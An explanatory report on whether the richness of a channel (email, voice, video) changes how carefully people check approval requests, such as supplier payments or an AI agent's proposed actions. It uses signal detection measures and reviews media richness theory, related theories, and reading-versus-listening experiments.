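# How channel richness shapes human trust in AI-generated requests

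## What a channel is, and the two ways a reviewer can fail

Many organisations require a person to approve a payment, a contract or a change to a computer system before it goes ahead. The request may arrive as text, a voice or a face on a video call. Psychologists, communication researchers and security specialists have studied whether the form of a request affects how closely people check it. A common claim is that the more lifelike a request is, the less people scrutinise it. Some evidence supports this claim and some contradicts it, so it remains a hypothesis.

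Suppose a finance manager receives a request to pay a supplier €48,000 into a new bank account. The request could be an email with the invoice number, the new account number and a note that the supplier has changed banks. It could be a voice message in which the purchasing director gives the same details and reads the account number aloud. Or the director could make a video call, so the manager can see a face and ask questions. Criminals are known to fake requests like this. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists $3 billion in losses for 2025 from business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect money.

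A channel is how a request reaches a person, whether by text, voice, video or face to face. Channel richness means how many cues a channel carries, how fast it allows feedback, and how natural and personal its language is. These criteria are close to those in Daft and Lengel's *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design* (1986). A voice message adds tone and hesitation to the words, but the recipient cannot interrupt it. A phone call allows interruption, so two requests that both arrive "by voice" can differ in richness. A video call also shows the caller's face.

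All three versions are approval requests, messages that ask a person to authorise a specific action before anyone carries it out. The sender can be a human or an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to take actions such as sending emails or making payments. For example, an agent that handles the firm's invoices might ask before it pays one. The operator is the person who supervises the agent and can approve, refuse or stop its actions. A speaking agent reports and asks for approval by synthetic voice, with or without a face.

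OpenAI's developer guide *Building Voice Agents* describes how such a request can work. The developer marks an action as needing approval. Before taking that action, the agent issues an approval request, and the developer's application can then show the operator buttons to approve or reject it. The operator may therefore hear about the €48,000 in conversation but decide on screen, so a single approval can involve two channels.

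The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a human to a decision does not by itself ensure better outcomes. How much a reviewer helps depends largely on what they can work out from the request.

### Who, what and whether

The finance manager has three questions to answer. The first is whether the request really comes from the purchasing director. The second is what exactly will happen, including which account will receive the money and whether the new details will apply only to this invoice or to every later one as well. The third is whether it should happen, which depends on whether the supplier delivered, whether the sum is right, and whether the firm has already paid.

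A reviewer can get one answer right and another wrong. A criminal who uses a voice clone, synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, is trying to make the manager answer "who" wrongly. If a genuine director misreads two digits of the account number, the manager can be right about "who" but seriously wrong about "what". Even with the correct digits, a genuine director may be asking the firm to pay the same invoice twice.

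A channel probably helps with some of these questions more than others. For a manager who knows the director, a voice or a face is some evidence of identity, though it becomes weaker evidence as imitations improve. The account number is easier to check in writing, because the manager can compare it with the one on file. Live conversation helps with "whether", because the manager can ask why the supplier changed banks. A richer channel could therefore improve one judgement and worsen another in the same call, and an experiment on spotting impostors does not measure how well people notice a wrong account number.

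The operator of an AI agent usually knows which agent is asking, but it is harder to know what the agent will do, because the description of the action comes from the agent. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), keeping a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that human "can independently see into the loop". An operator who hears "I'm ready to pay the supplier's invoice" and agrees has approved a description, and may never have looked at the payment instruction, which contains the account number.

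### Sensitivity and leniency

In this report, a request is bad if a reviewer who knew all the facts would refuse it, and good otherwise. The catch rate is the share of bad requests that a reviewer refuses, and the false-stop rate is the share of good requests that the reviewer refuses. Neither rate means much alone, because a manager who refuses every payment request has a perfect catch rate but also blocks every good payment to suppliers.

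Signal detection theory can combine the two. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener can hear a faint tone. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using it for people who oversee AI. Applied to approvals, the theory assumes that every request arouses some suspicion. Bad requests arouse more on average, but a clumsy genuine email can look worse than a polished fraud, so on a graph the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The reviewer refuses any request whose suspicion passes a threshold.

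A reviewer can then let bad requests through for two different reasons. The curves may lie so close together that no threshold separates them well, which is a problem of sensitivity, written d′. Or the threshold may sit so high that the reviewer approves even fairly suspicious requests, which is leniency, measured by the criterion c. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas, which for approval requests become:

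d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-stop rate)

c = −½[z(catch rate) + z(false-stop rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, the one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It gives the point below which that proportion of the curve lies. Half the curve lies below its centre, so z(50%) is 0. Likewise z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. The value of d′ is the distance between the peaks of the two suspicion curves in standard deviations, and a d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell bad requests from good ones at all. The value of c is the distance of the threshold from the neutral point where the curves cross. Positive c means lenient and negative c means strict. (Researchers who count an acceptance as the "hit" get the opposite sign.)

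An invented example has one person who reads requests and two who hear them:

| Reviewer | Refuses bad requests | Refuses good requests | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Listener A | 60% | 8% | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| Listener B | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |

For the reader, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68, and c is 0 because the two z values cancel. For listener A, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(8%) is −1.41, so d′, their difference, is 1.66 and c, minus half their sum, is 0.58. For listener B, the z values are 0.25 and −0.25, so c is 0 and d′ is 0.51 when calculated from the unrounded values.

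Both listeners approve 40% of the bad requests, twice the reader's share, but for different reasons. Listener A tells bad requests from good ones as well as the reader does (a gap of 0.02 in d′ is negligible) but has to be more suspicious before refusing. Listener B is worse at telling them apart, and refuses good requests twice as often as the reader while also approving twice as many bad ones. A firm that counted only its losses would miss this difference.

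The two listeners need different remedies. If listener A moved the threshold back to neutral, A would catch about 80% of bad requests and refuse about 20% of good ones, matching the reader. An instruction to refuse when in doubt might be enough. If listener B moved the threshold far enough to catch 80% of bad requests, B would also refuse about 63% of good ones. B needs better evidence, such as the old and new account numbers side by side in writing, or an independent check, meaning confirmation through a channel and contact details that the requester did not supply.

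Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold moves. The remedies based on this diagnosis would fail if the cause were falling sensitivity. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, simulated the costs and benefits of different ways to protect people from phishing emails. In their model, making people less ready to treat emails as legitimate had a greater net benefit than making them better at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones. That estimate depends on how people behave when reading email, so it may not hold for phone calls.

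The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov regard equal width as especially doubtful in some tasks, and if the widths differ, d′ changes somewhat even when only the threshold has moved. Small differences in d′ between channels are therefore weak evidence. The formulas also fail at rates of 0% and 100%, where z is infinite, and a reviewer who sees ten bad requests may well refuse all ten. A common correction adds half a refusal to each count and one request to each total, so that ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11.

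An experiment that varied a screen display and involved no speech found a pattern close to listener A's. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right three times in four. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with an explanation for each. Between the sparsest display and the fullest, refusals of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, and refusals of correct advice fell from 32.2% to 22.6%. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.31 for the sparse display and 0.38 for the full one, while c rises from 0.31 to 0.56. People followed the advice more but were hardly better at judging it. The drop in refusals of correct advice is the more certain of the two. A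 test across all four displays did not detect the drop in refusals of wrong advice, though people who saw the separate verdicts refused wrong advice less often than those who did not (35.8% against 41.9%, p = .040).

The participants with the fullest display were still right more often, 66.9% of the time against 61.8%, because most of the advice they followed was correct, so leniency is not always a fault. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds something similar in a mathematical model, where accepting more advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person.

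How lenient a reviewer should be depends on how common bad requests are and what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same measures to people checking AI-assisted work, defines over-reliance as "a criterion too lenient for the stakes" and includes the standard formula for the best threshold. If correct decisions are given no separate value, the formula multiplies the ratio of good requests to bad ones by the ratio of the cost of a false stop to the cost of a miss, takes the natural logarithm of the result, and divides it by d′ to give the best c. Suppose that wrongly refusing a payment costs €100 in delay and phone calls, that wrongly approving one costs the whole €48,000, and that the reviewer has the reader's d′ of 1.68. If one request in twenty is bad, the best c is about −1.9, far stricter than anyone's in the table.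 If one in a thousand is bad, it is about 0.44, close to listener A's.

### What trust ratings and approval rates leave open

Approval rates are not a reliable measure of scrutiny. Suppose each of the three invented reviewers gets 1,000 requests, 50 of them bad. The reader approves 770, listener A approves 894 and listener B approves 590. Listener B approves the fewest but is the worst at telling bad requests from good ones, while listener A approves the most and tells them apart as well as the reader does. A higher approval rate on video calls would therefore not by itself show that people had checked less, since the requests they received by video could also have been better.

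Trust ratings are an even less direct measure of a reviewer's decisions. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) draws the usual distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour. A manager may find the director's voice reassuring, give it a high score on a questionnaire and still compare the account numbers. After reviewing 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, Raees and Papangelis argued in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) that trust measurements do not show whether people rely on advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) even relied more on AI systems than on human experts, though they trusted the experts more.

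Overall accuracy can also hide a change in the threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Those who received an AI recommendation needed less evidence to declare the theme present than those who worked without AI. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect where they set the threshold.

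To tell leniency from poor sensitivity, researchers need to send people both good and bad requests and count the refusals of each. A company that tests its staff only with fake fraud attempts learns its catch rate, but not how often staff refuse good requests. If staff give in more often on the phone than by email, the company cannot tell whether they are more lenient on the phone or worse at telling good requests from bad ones.

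## What media richness theory and later theories predict about scrutiny

Media richness theory began as an explanation of how managers make sense of confusing situations. *Information Richness* (Daft and Lengel, 1983) describes a business school dean who had ten special pay rises to award. Department heads nominated 17 professors and summarised each one's record on one page. The dean could not choose between them, so the heads scored each professor on a ten-point scale, and those with the highest averages received the pay rises. Several professors complained that the best work had gone unrewarded. The following year the dean and the heads debated the records for a whole day, and the faculty accepted the result.

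More numbers would not have helped in the first year, because nobody had settled how to compare an article in a finance journal with one in a marketing journal. In their 1986 paper, Daft and Lengel separate two problems that the dean's story combines. Uncertainty is a lack of information, as in twenty questions, where each yes-or-no answer narrows the possibilities. Equivocality means that a situation has several conflicting interpretations, so people may not know which questions to ask. They have to talk until they agree on what the situation is.

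Channels differ in how well they support that kind of talk. In media richness theory, they are ranked by feedback, cues, personal focus and variety of language. Face-to-face conversation comes first, followed by the telephone, personal letters and memos, formal documents and, last, tables of numbers. The ranking does not include email or video calls. By the same criteria, a video call would probably fall between a face-to-face conversation and a phone call, and an email near a letter, though with faster replies.

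The theory's main claim is that organisations do better when the richness of the channel fits the problem. Daft and Lengel describe a fashion chain whose new chief executive replaced store visits and breakfast meetings with financial reports, and lost the job within two years. Stories like this illustrate the claim more than they test it. A channel can also be too rich for the problem. A meeting about a routine matter can waste time, and Daft and Lengel warn that facial expressions and other cues may distract the listener from the message.

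Media richness theory does not address trust or vigilance. The 1986 paper defines richness as the ability of information "to change understanding within a time interval", and by that definition a persuasive fraudulent message is also rich. The theory describes colleagues who want to understand each other, so it treats a shared interpretation as a success. That does not hold when a finance manager comes to share a criminal's interpretation of an invoice.

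### What the theory implies for approvals

The theory still has consequences for someone who checks requests. Whether an account number matches the one on file is a yes-or-no question, and so is whether the amount matches the invoice. These are low-equivocality tasks, so a lean channel suits them. A director who reads the digits aloud on a video call adds many cues, none of which bears on whether the digits are right. (Daft and Lengel cite an estimate that words carry only 7% of the content of face-to-face communication. The research behind it concerned feelings and attitudes, and the figure cannot hold for an account number.)

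Suppose an AI agent asks for permission to "tidy up the supplier records". This could mean merging duplicate entries or deleting every supplier the firm has not paid in the past year. An operator who reads the request may settle on one meaning without noticing the other. A conversation gives both sides a chance to discover the difference if the operator can ask questions, so a recorded voice message would help much less.

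Media richness theory therefore implies that a richer channel raises sensitivity for ambiguous plans but leaves it unchanged or lowers it for routine details. The theory implies nothing about leniency. It also assumes that someone chooses the channel to suit the task, whereas in a fraud the criminal usually chooses it.

### Presence and realism

The theories that bear on leniency concern how other people seem to us through a channel. Short, Williams and Christie proposed social presence theory in 1976, a decade before Daft and Lengel's better-known paper. They argued that channels differ in how strongly they give the impression that another person is there. In *Paradox of Richness*, Robert and Dennis (2005) summarise the theory as holding that memos are good for passing on information, while face-to-face discussion is better for negotiation.

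Social presence theory does not mention approval requests either, but it fairly naturally suggests that refusing a person who seems present is awkward, particularly if the refusal implies that they might be a fraud. A manager can put off an email or decline it without seeing anyone's reaction. If that awkwardness affects decisions, reviewers will be more lenient on video calls, though not necessarily worse at telling genuine requests from fraudulent ones.

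Burgoon, Bonito and colleagues (2002), in *Testing the Interactivity Principle*, make a similar argument about physical closeness. They expected closeness to strengthen truth bias, the tendency to judge messages true more often than the facts warrant, and distance to reduce concern about protecting the other person's face or keeping the relationship friendly. Separately, they suggest that highly interactive communication may make people worse at spotting faulty information, which would lower sensitivity. Their experiment had a broader result than either prediction about scrutiny, finding that closeness and nonverbal cues affected how participants judged each other and how well they did on a decision task.

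S. Shyam Sundar's 2008 MAIN model deals directly with credibility. It is named for four groups of digital media features: modality, agency, interactivity and navigability. Each feature can trigger a heuristic, or mental shortcut, that shapes how believable the content seems. Modality features can trigger the realism heuristic, by which people trust what looks or sounds like real life because they assume a recording is harder to fake than text.

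That reasoning held for most of the history of recorded sound and film. It fails when voice clones are cheap to make, because a good clone triggers the heuristic just as a genuine voice does. If the voice makes good and bad requests seem less suspicious by about the same amount, leniency rises and sensitivity stays the same, as with listener A in the previous section.

The MAIN model as a whole makes less definite predictions. Sundar lists many heuristics, and some make the same feature count against a message, as when elaborate presentation seems like a distraction. The model also includes a machine heuristic, under which people credit machines with accuracy and freedom from bias, so a speaking agent with a very human voice might gain trust through the realism heuristic and lose it through the machine heuristic. With so many heuristics, the model can fit almost any result after the fact,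 so the realism heuristic needs separate tests, such as the later experiments with smart speakers.

### Effort, and the chance to look again

Another group of theories concerns how hard it is to take in a message. In his media naturalness theory, from the early 2000s, Ned Kock argues that the brain handles speech more easily than writing because humans evolved communicating face to face, mostly by speech, long before they wrote. The theory predicts that the less a channel resembles face-to-face conversation, the more effort it takes, the more ambiguity it creates, and the less exciting it is. Kock gives speech more weight than facial expressions, so switching from email to telephone should matter more than switching from telephone to video.

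This suggests that a spoken explanation would help a tired reviewer understand a badly written request, and perhaps improve the reviewer's sensitivity. Kock adds that people often compensate for an unnatural channel by taking more care, and may then do as well as they would in person. The advantage of speech could therefore be small among people who write to each other all day. The theory also concerns the effort of following another person's meaning, which is a different task from comparing two long numbers.

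Dennis and Valacich's media synchronicity theory, set out in 1999 and later revised with Robert Fuller, is more useful for that job. It divides communication into conveyance and convergence. In convergence, people agree on what information means, and fast back-and-forth helps them do so. In conveyance, people pass on new information and need time to digest it. This works better over channels that let the sender revise a message before sending it and let the recipient go back over it. Dennis and Valacich call the recipient's ability to go back over a message reprocessability.

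Checking a payment is mostly conveyance, so the theory predicts lower sensitivity on a live call, where the manager cannot replay the digits the director reads out. A voice message is less rich than a call, but the manager can replay it, and an email is easier still to recheck. The prediction would no longer hold if the manager had the written payment instruction on screen during the call.

Robert and Dennis build on the same property but add attention, drawing on the elaboration likelihood model, Petty and Cacioppo's theory of persuasion. It holds that people weigh the merits of a message only if they are both motivated and able to do so. Otherwise they rely on peripheral cues, such as how credible or attractive the source seems. Someone who has joined a video call is motivated to pay attention, because they have already committed time to it and cannot easily read something else unnoticed.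 But social convention requires a prompt answer, which leaves little time to think or look things up. An email recipient can study the message for an hour but can also never open it. The paradox in Robert and Dennis's title is that a richer channel makes people more motivated to weigh a message but less able to.

Robert and Dennis give the example of a chief executive whose head of technology asks in person for money for a highly complex project. They predict that the chief executive, unable to work through the proposal on the spot, will refuse it, postpone the decision, or approve it out of trust in the colleague's expertise. Only the last of these responses is lenient. A person can work through a simple request on the spot, and Robert and Dennis expect them to think about it more carefully in a rich channel than in a lean one. This prediction contradicts the claim that richer channels generally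 reduce scrutiny.

In support, Robert and Dennis cite an analysis of 241 studies in which the presence of other people improved speed and accuracy on simple tasks and worsened both on complex ones. Because those people were physically present, the studies are only indirect evidence about the effect of a face on a screen. M. Lynne Markus observed a closer parallel when a supervisor called Ted took an emergency phone call from a subordinate. Ted pulled up the email the subordinate had already sent, read it in silence for a few seconds, spoke a few short sentences into the phone and hung up. Robert and Dennis see this as a sensible division of labour, in which the email provides the details and the call secures attention. But Ted took only a few seconds to consider an emergency, and he did so while the caller waited.

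Robert and Dennis appear to directly contradict Daft and Lengel, who would discuss a difficult matter face to face. Part of the conflict comes from the word "complex", which the 1983 report uses for problems that are hard to analyse. A request can have many parts without being ambiguous. Reading seems better for a request of that kind, such as a forty-page contract, while conversation seems better for a short but ambiguous one, such as "tidy up the supplier records". The two theories do conflict over a plan that is both long and ambiguous, for which Robert and Dennis recommend switching between channels.

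According to Carlson and Zmud's channel expansion theory, people find a channel richer as they gain experience with the channel, the topic, the organisation and the other person, so its richness may not be fixed. A manager who has exchanged hundreds of emails with the purchasing director may notice an unusual greeting that a new employee would miss. Experience could therefore make people more sensitive to such cues in any channel and narrow the gap between email and phone. According to Robert and Dennis, Carlson and Zmud found general support for the theory but little for the effect of experience with the topic. They measured how rich people perceived a channel to be, not whether people caught anything wrong.

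### Belief as the default

Timothy Levine's truth-default theory gives the channel a smaller role. Levine argues that people ordinarily believe what others tell them and do not consider the possibility of deceit until something prompts them to. The prompt may be an obvious motive to lie, a suspicious manner, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, or a warning from someone else. Believing by default works well because most messages are honest.

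Most of these prompts are available in any channel. A new account number conflicts with the one on file whether the manager reads it or hears it. Voice and video add the speaker's manner, which Levine considers a poor guide to honesty because some people seem honest when they lie and others seem shifty when they tell the truth. A richer channel would then make reviewers more lenient towards confident speakers and stricter towards nervous ones, with little change on average. Sensitivity might fall slightly if reviewers gave more weight to manner and less to better evidence.

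Levine expects questions to help when people can check the answers. A manager on a live call could ask which delivery the invoice covers and compare the answer with the warehouse record. The same question would work by email, because the benefit comes from the record. A later section covers lie-detection experiments relevant to how much people can learn from a face or voice alone.

### The predictions compared

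Most of these theories were not designed to explain approvals, so the predictions below are derived from their mechanisms. "None" means the theory gives no clear reason to expect a change.

| Theory | Effect of a richer channel on sensitivity | Effect on leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Media richness | Raises it for ambiguous plans; lowers it or does nothing for routine details | None |
| Social presence | None | Raises it |
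| MAIN model (realism heuristic) | None | Raises it |
| Media naturalness | Raises it where understanding takes effort; less so with practice | None |
| Channel expansion | Depends on experience; the gap between channels narrows | None |
| Media synchronicity | Lowers it for details; raises it for agreeing on meaning | None |
| Paradox of richness | Raises it for simple requests; lowers it for complex ones | Mixed: the reviewer may refuse, postpone or trust the sender |
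| Truth-default | Little or none, unless the reviewer asks questions with checkable answers | Little on average; depends on how honest the sender seems |

Only two of the eight theories clearly predict the leniency that the common claim about lifelike requests seems to refer to. The others mostly concern sensitivity, and several predict that it will rise in some cases. A single experiment could support one theory without contradicting the others. For instance, if people approved more requests by phone, that would fit social presence theory, but it would not count against media synchronicity theory unless the experiment also measured sensitivity.

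The predictions in the table differ most for simple requests, such as a payment to a known supplier. Robert and Dennis expect a rich channel to improve scrutiny because it secures attention, while media synchronicity theory predicts that it will weaken scrutiny because the listener cannot go back over the details. A call may help reviewers who skim emails and hinder those who read them properly.

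### How media richness theory has fared in tests

The evidence for media richness theory is weak even on its own subject. Much of the early evidence concerned which channels managers chose, but a manager's preference for discussing hard problems in person doesn't show that doing so leads to better decisions. In a 2005 review, Robert and Dennis cited five studies that supported the theory and ten with mixed results or no support. Markus, for example, asked people how they would communicate something complicated to someone far away, and only 42.9% chose the telephone, as the theory predicted.

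Dennis and Kinney's *Testing Media Richness Theory in the New Media* (1998) directly tested whether matching a channel's richness to the task improves performance. Pairs of people made decisions by computer-mediated text or by video, and the study varied the number of cues, the speed of feedback and the equivocality of the task. Participants perceived the differences in richness, but matching richness to the task did not improve their decision quality, speed, movement towards agreement or satisfaction. Text made decisions slower, and slowed them more on the less equivocal task, where the theory would expect a lean channel to do best.

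Slower decisions are not necessarily worse, and a delay may be useful to someone checking a payment. The result on quality is harder for the theory to explain. It weakens but does not refute the derived prediction that a conversation helps with ambiguous plans, because two people working on a decision together differ from a reviewer who has to find out what someone else intends. Burgoon and colleagues were also sceptical of the assumption that face-to-face communication is superior, and argued that people can make up for what a leaner channel lacks if they have enough time and motivation.

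Robert and Dennis cite several studies in which groups using video spent less time stating and clarifying issues, or were less focused on the task, than groups using only audio. These findings are consistent with Daft and Lengel's own warning about distracting cues, but not with a simple rule that more cues bring more understanding.

### Trust and honesty in different channels

Richer channels have tended to make people cooperate more. In *To be or not to be trusted*, Rockmann and Northcraft (2008) compared computer-mediated, video and face-to-face communication in two studies. Each study used a different social dilemma, in which everyone gains if all cooperate, but each person can gain more by defecting, which means letting the others cooperate alone. They also examined whether participants lied to each other.

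More than 200 undergraduates took part in the study, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Relying too much on e-mail bad for business, study says*. Trust and cooperation were highest face to face, lower by video and lowest by email. Rockmann told The Daily Illini (2010) that people were unwilling to lie by video or in person but more opportunistic by email.

Rockmann and Northcraft distinguished cognitive trust, which is confidence that someone is competent and reliable, from affective trust, which rests on an emotional bond. *To be or not to be trusted* reports that cognitive trust statistically accounted for the link between richness and defection in the first study, while affective trust accounted for the link between richness and deception in both studies. The finding about deception is therefore better supported, but it is less secure than the effect of the channel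 itself, because the researchers could assign people to channels but not to levels of trust.

An earlier experiment suggests that voice alone may provide most of the benefit of a richer channel. In *Effects of Four Computer-Mediated Communications Channels on Trust Development*, Bos, Olson and colleagues (2002) had groups play a social dilemma game by text chat, audio, video or face to face. Groups using any of the three richer channels cooperated significantly more than groups using text, and the audio and video groups came close to those who met face to face. But cooperation took longer to develop over audio and video, which Bos and colleagues called delayed trust.

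Neither experiment asked anyone to approve or refuse a request that might be fraudulent, so neither gives a catch rate. They do show that there is some reason to trust people more in a rich channel. If colleagues lie less on video than by email, a smaller share of their video requests will be bad, and a reviewer should be somewhat more lenient with those requests. In the previous section's example with one bad request in a thousand, halving that share would raise the best c from about 0.44 to about 0.85.

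This reasoning holds only if the channel influences the person who makes the request. A student who has just talked to a partner face to face may feel bad about lying to them. A criminal with a voice clone decided to lie before the call began, and chose the phone because it might help. There is also no obvious reason why an AI agent would propose fewer bad payments when it asks for approval aloud. A manager who has learned from honest colleagues that people are more truthful on a call could easily apply that lesson to a voice-clone call or an AI agent's spoken request.

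## Experiments in which people read or heard the same problem

The theories in the previous section disagree about whether speech helps or hinders a reviewer. The simplest test is to give people the same words in writing or aloud and compare their answers. Geipel and Keysar (2022), in *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought*, did this in five experiments with 1,243 people, or 1,366 counting an extra group that read text in small pieces. The problems had tempting wrong answers, and listeners gave those answers more often than readers in all five experiments.

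### Trick questions, riddles and syllogisms

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard the ark, people usually say two, although the ark was Noah's. The first experiment used trivia questions with false premises like this one. Each of 89 people answered 30 questions online, reading half and hearing the other half in a neutral voice. Each half contained five questions with a false premise and ten sound ones. Participants were warned that some questions might contain a mistake, and they could reject a question by pressing a button marked "Wrong". They rejected 53% of the false-premise questions they read and 43% of those they heard. For sound questions, the figures were 3% and 4%.

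This experiment is the closest of the five to an approval task because it gives both a catch rate and a false-stop rate. The pooled rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 1.96 for reading and 1.57 for listening, while response bias (c) is nearly the same (0.90 and 0.96). Listening seems to have lowered sensitivity without making people more lenient. The calculation is rough because false stops were rare. If both false-stop rates were 3.5%, the difference in d′ would shrink from 0.38 to 0.25.

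The difference appeared only among people who listened first. Geipel and Keysar suggest that reading first put people in an analytic frame of mind, which then helped them with the spoken questions. But practice could produce the same pattern. If everyone improved in the second half, the gap would widen for people who listened first and close for those who read first.

The second experiment used riddles from a verbal form of the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people override the first answer that comes to mind. In one riddle, a runner overtakes the person in second place, and people must say what place the runner is in now. The answer is second, but many people say first. In a Chicago laboratory, 353 people read or heard five such riddles and two control questions with no tempting wrong answer, such as what Rudolph's nose did to help guide Santa's sleigh. Readers got 88%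 of the control questions right and listeners 87%, so the listeners evidently understood what they heard.

The third experiment repeated the comparison in Beijing with 389 native Mandarin speakers, because Chinese characters represent sounds very differently from an alphabet. Readers did 15 percentage points worse on the tempting riddles than on the control problems, and listeners did 26 points worse. Connection faults disrupted the recordings for some listeners, but the result was similar when those listeners were excluded (16 points for readers and 25 for listeners). The size of the overall gap between the channels suggests that listeners also did slightly worse on the control problems, though the faults may explain part of that.

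The fourth experiment used the English riddles again, and the fifth used syllogisms, in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. For example, all living things need water, and roses need water, so roses are living things. The conclusion is true but does not follow, because the premises allow roses to be a nonliving thing that needs water. Each participant judged 12 syllogisms, six valid with an unbelievable conclusion and six invalid with a believable one.

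The table gives the results for the problems with tempting wrong answers, except in Beijing, where Geipel and Keysar reported only the gaps. Cohen's d, which is not the same as d′, is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Task | People | Readers correct | Listeners correct | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia with a false premise | 89 | 53% | 43% | 0.32 |
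| Riddles, Chicago | 353 | 35% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Riddles, online, ordinary text | 263 | 54% | 37% | 0.73 |
| Riddles, online, text in pieces | 239 | 47% | 37% | 0.43 |
| Syllogisms, text in pieces | 149 | 60% | 54% | 0.34 |

The result for syllogisms is the weakest. Listeners did barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference between the groups was significant on one test (p = .041) but not quite on another (p = .051). Geipel and Keysar conclude that listeners relied more on whether they believed the syllogism's conclusion. But logic and belief conflicted in every syllogism, so a wrong guess looked the same as an answer based on belief, and the listeners may just have guessed more.

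### Text in small pieces

In the first three experiments, readers could reread a problem before they clicked to the answer page, while listeners heard it only once. The fourth experiment used its extra group to test whether this explained the difference. This group read each riddle one phrase per screen, with the question last, and could not go back.

People who saw the riddle in pieces did worse than those who saw it whole but better than listeners. Being able to look back therefore explains some of the advantage of reading, probably a little under half, and leaves about ten percentage points unexplained. Readers in the syllogism experiment also saw the text in pieces, and they still did better than listeners, but by a smaller margin.

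The readers still decided when to move on. Someone who saw a phrase about overtaking the person in second place could think about it for ten seconds before clicking, but a listener could not pause the speaker. The control therefore rules out looking back as the whole explanation, but readers may still have benefited from setting their own pace.

### New technologies sound better than they read

Related experiments concerned opinions instead of puzzles. In *Language modality influences risk perception*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2023) gave 984 people descriptions of the advantages and disadvantages of unfamiliar technologies, such as vaccine strips and a wireless charging mat. Participants read or heard the descriptions, then rated each technology's risks and benefits from 1 to 9.

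In the first experiment, listeners rated the benefits 2.37 points above the risks on average, and readers 1.62 points. The gaps were 2.03 for listeners and 1.50 for readers in the second experiment, and 1.28 and 0.30 in the third. The third also included nuclear energy, pesticides and genetically modified food, which people already had opinions about. The channel made no difference for these topics.

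Listeners also felt more positive about the new technologies, and these feelings statistically accounted for part of the effect. The speaker's charm probably does not explain the effect in the first experiment, because the readers saw the same photograph of him and heard him give the instructions. The effects were small, and the channel explained about 1% to 3% of the relevant variation in ratings.

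These results look more like leniency than the puzzle results do, but nobody knows the correct rating for a vaccine strip, so the readers may have been too harsh. Geipel and colleagues also note that people generally liked the technologies in the study. Speech might strengthen whatever feeling people have, so an unappealing product such as insect-based food might seem worse when described aloud. If approval requests worked the same way, a dubious request might seem more dubious by phone, which would help the reviewer.

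A finance manager has firm expectations about a monthly payment to a known supplier, but an operator may have none about an AI agent's plan to reorganise a database. If the difference between new and familiar technologies carries over to approvals, the channel would affect the manager less than the operator.

### Why listeners did worse

Education researchers have studied how the disappearance of speech affects learning. Chen, Allen and Waterman (2026), in *The Relationship Between Cognitive Offloading and the Transient Information Effect*, describe the transient information effect as poorer learning when information disappears before people have processed it properly. Leahy and Sweller, in *Cognitive load theory and the effects of transient information on the modality effect*, taught people to read a contour map. They found that long spoken explanations worked worse than the same explanations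 in writing, but that speech worked better for much shorter passages.

People also have more trouble with speech than with writing when they must combine information from different parts of a message. Ayres, Singh and Marcus found that writing worked better for such tasks, even when the speech was broken into segments. This finding is relevant to long approval requests, in which a condition near the start may change the meaning of an action near the end. It is less convincing as an explanation for the Moses question, which is only one sentence long.

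The speaker's control of the pace is a more likely explanation. In a study of 724 people, Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav (2019), in *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice*, found that people followed spoken product recommendations more often than handwritten ones, even though the spoken recommender seemed less human to them. This is hard to explain with social presence theory, which predicts that a more human source would have more influence. Reese (2023), in *Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen*, describes another test by the same researchers, in which each written word disappeared shortly after it appeared and people followed the recommendations as often as spoken ones. The researchers think that disappearing words create an urge to act on them.

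Two master's theses supervised by Keysar also fixed the pace of reading, and neither found that the channel affected the main task. In *Lay Rationalism in Speech and Writing* (Rodriguez-Cruz, 2023), 400 people chose between practical and pleasant options, such as an expensive chocolate shaped like a cockroach and a cheaper one shaped like a heart. The text ran as a video at a fixed speed. People chose the practical option 52% of the time after reading and 54% after listening. In *To Write or Not to Write* (Brown, 2021), 192 people tried to find a word that links three others, such as "ice" for "cream", "skate" and "water". Each written word stayed on the screen for as long as the spoken word lasted. Readers and listeners both solved 41% of the puzzles.

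So the advantage of reading persisted when readers controlled the pace, and there was no sign of it in three studies where they did not. This suggests that control of the pace matters but does not establish it, because the tasks also differed. A choice of chocolate has no right answer, and Brown had fewer participants than the 274 a power analysis called for. Listeners in Rodriguez-Cruz's experiment took about 30% longer to choose, and the extra thought may have hidden an effect. A better test would show the original riddles as text at the speaker's pace.

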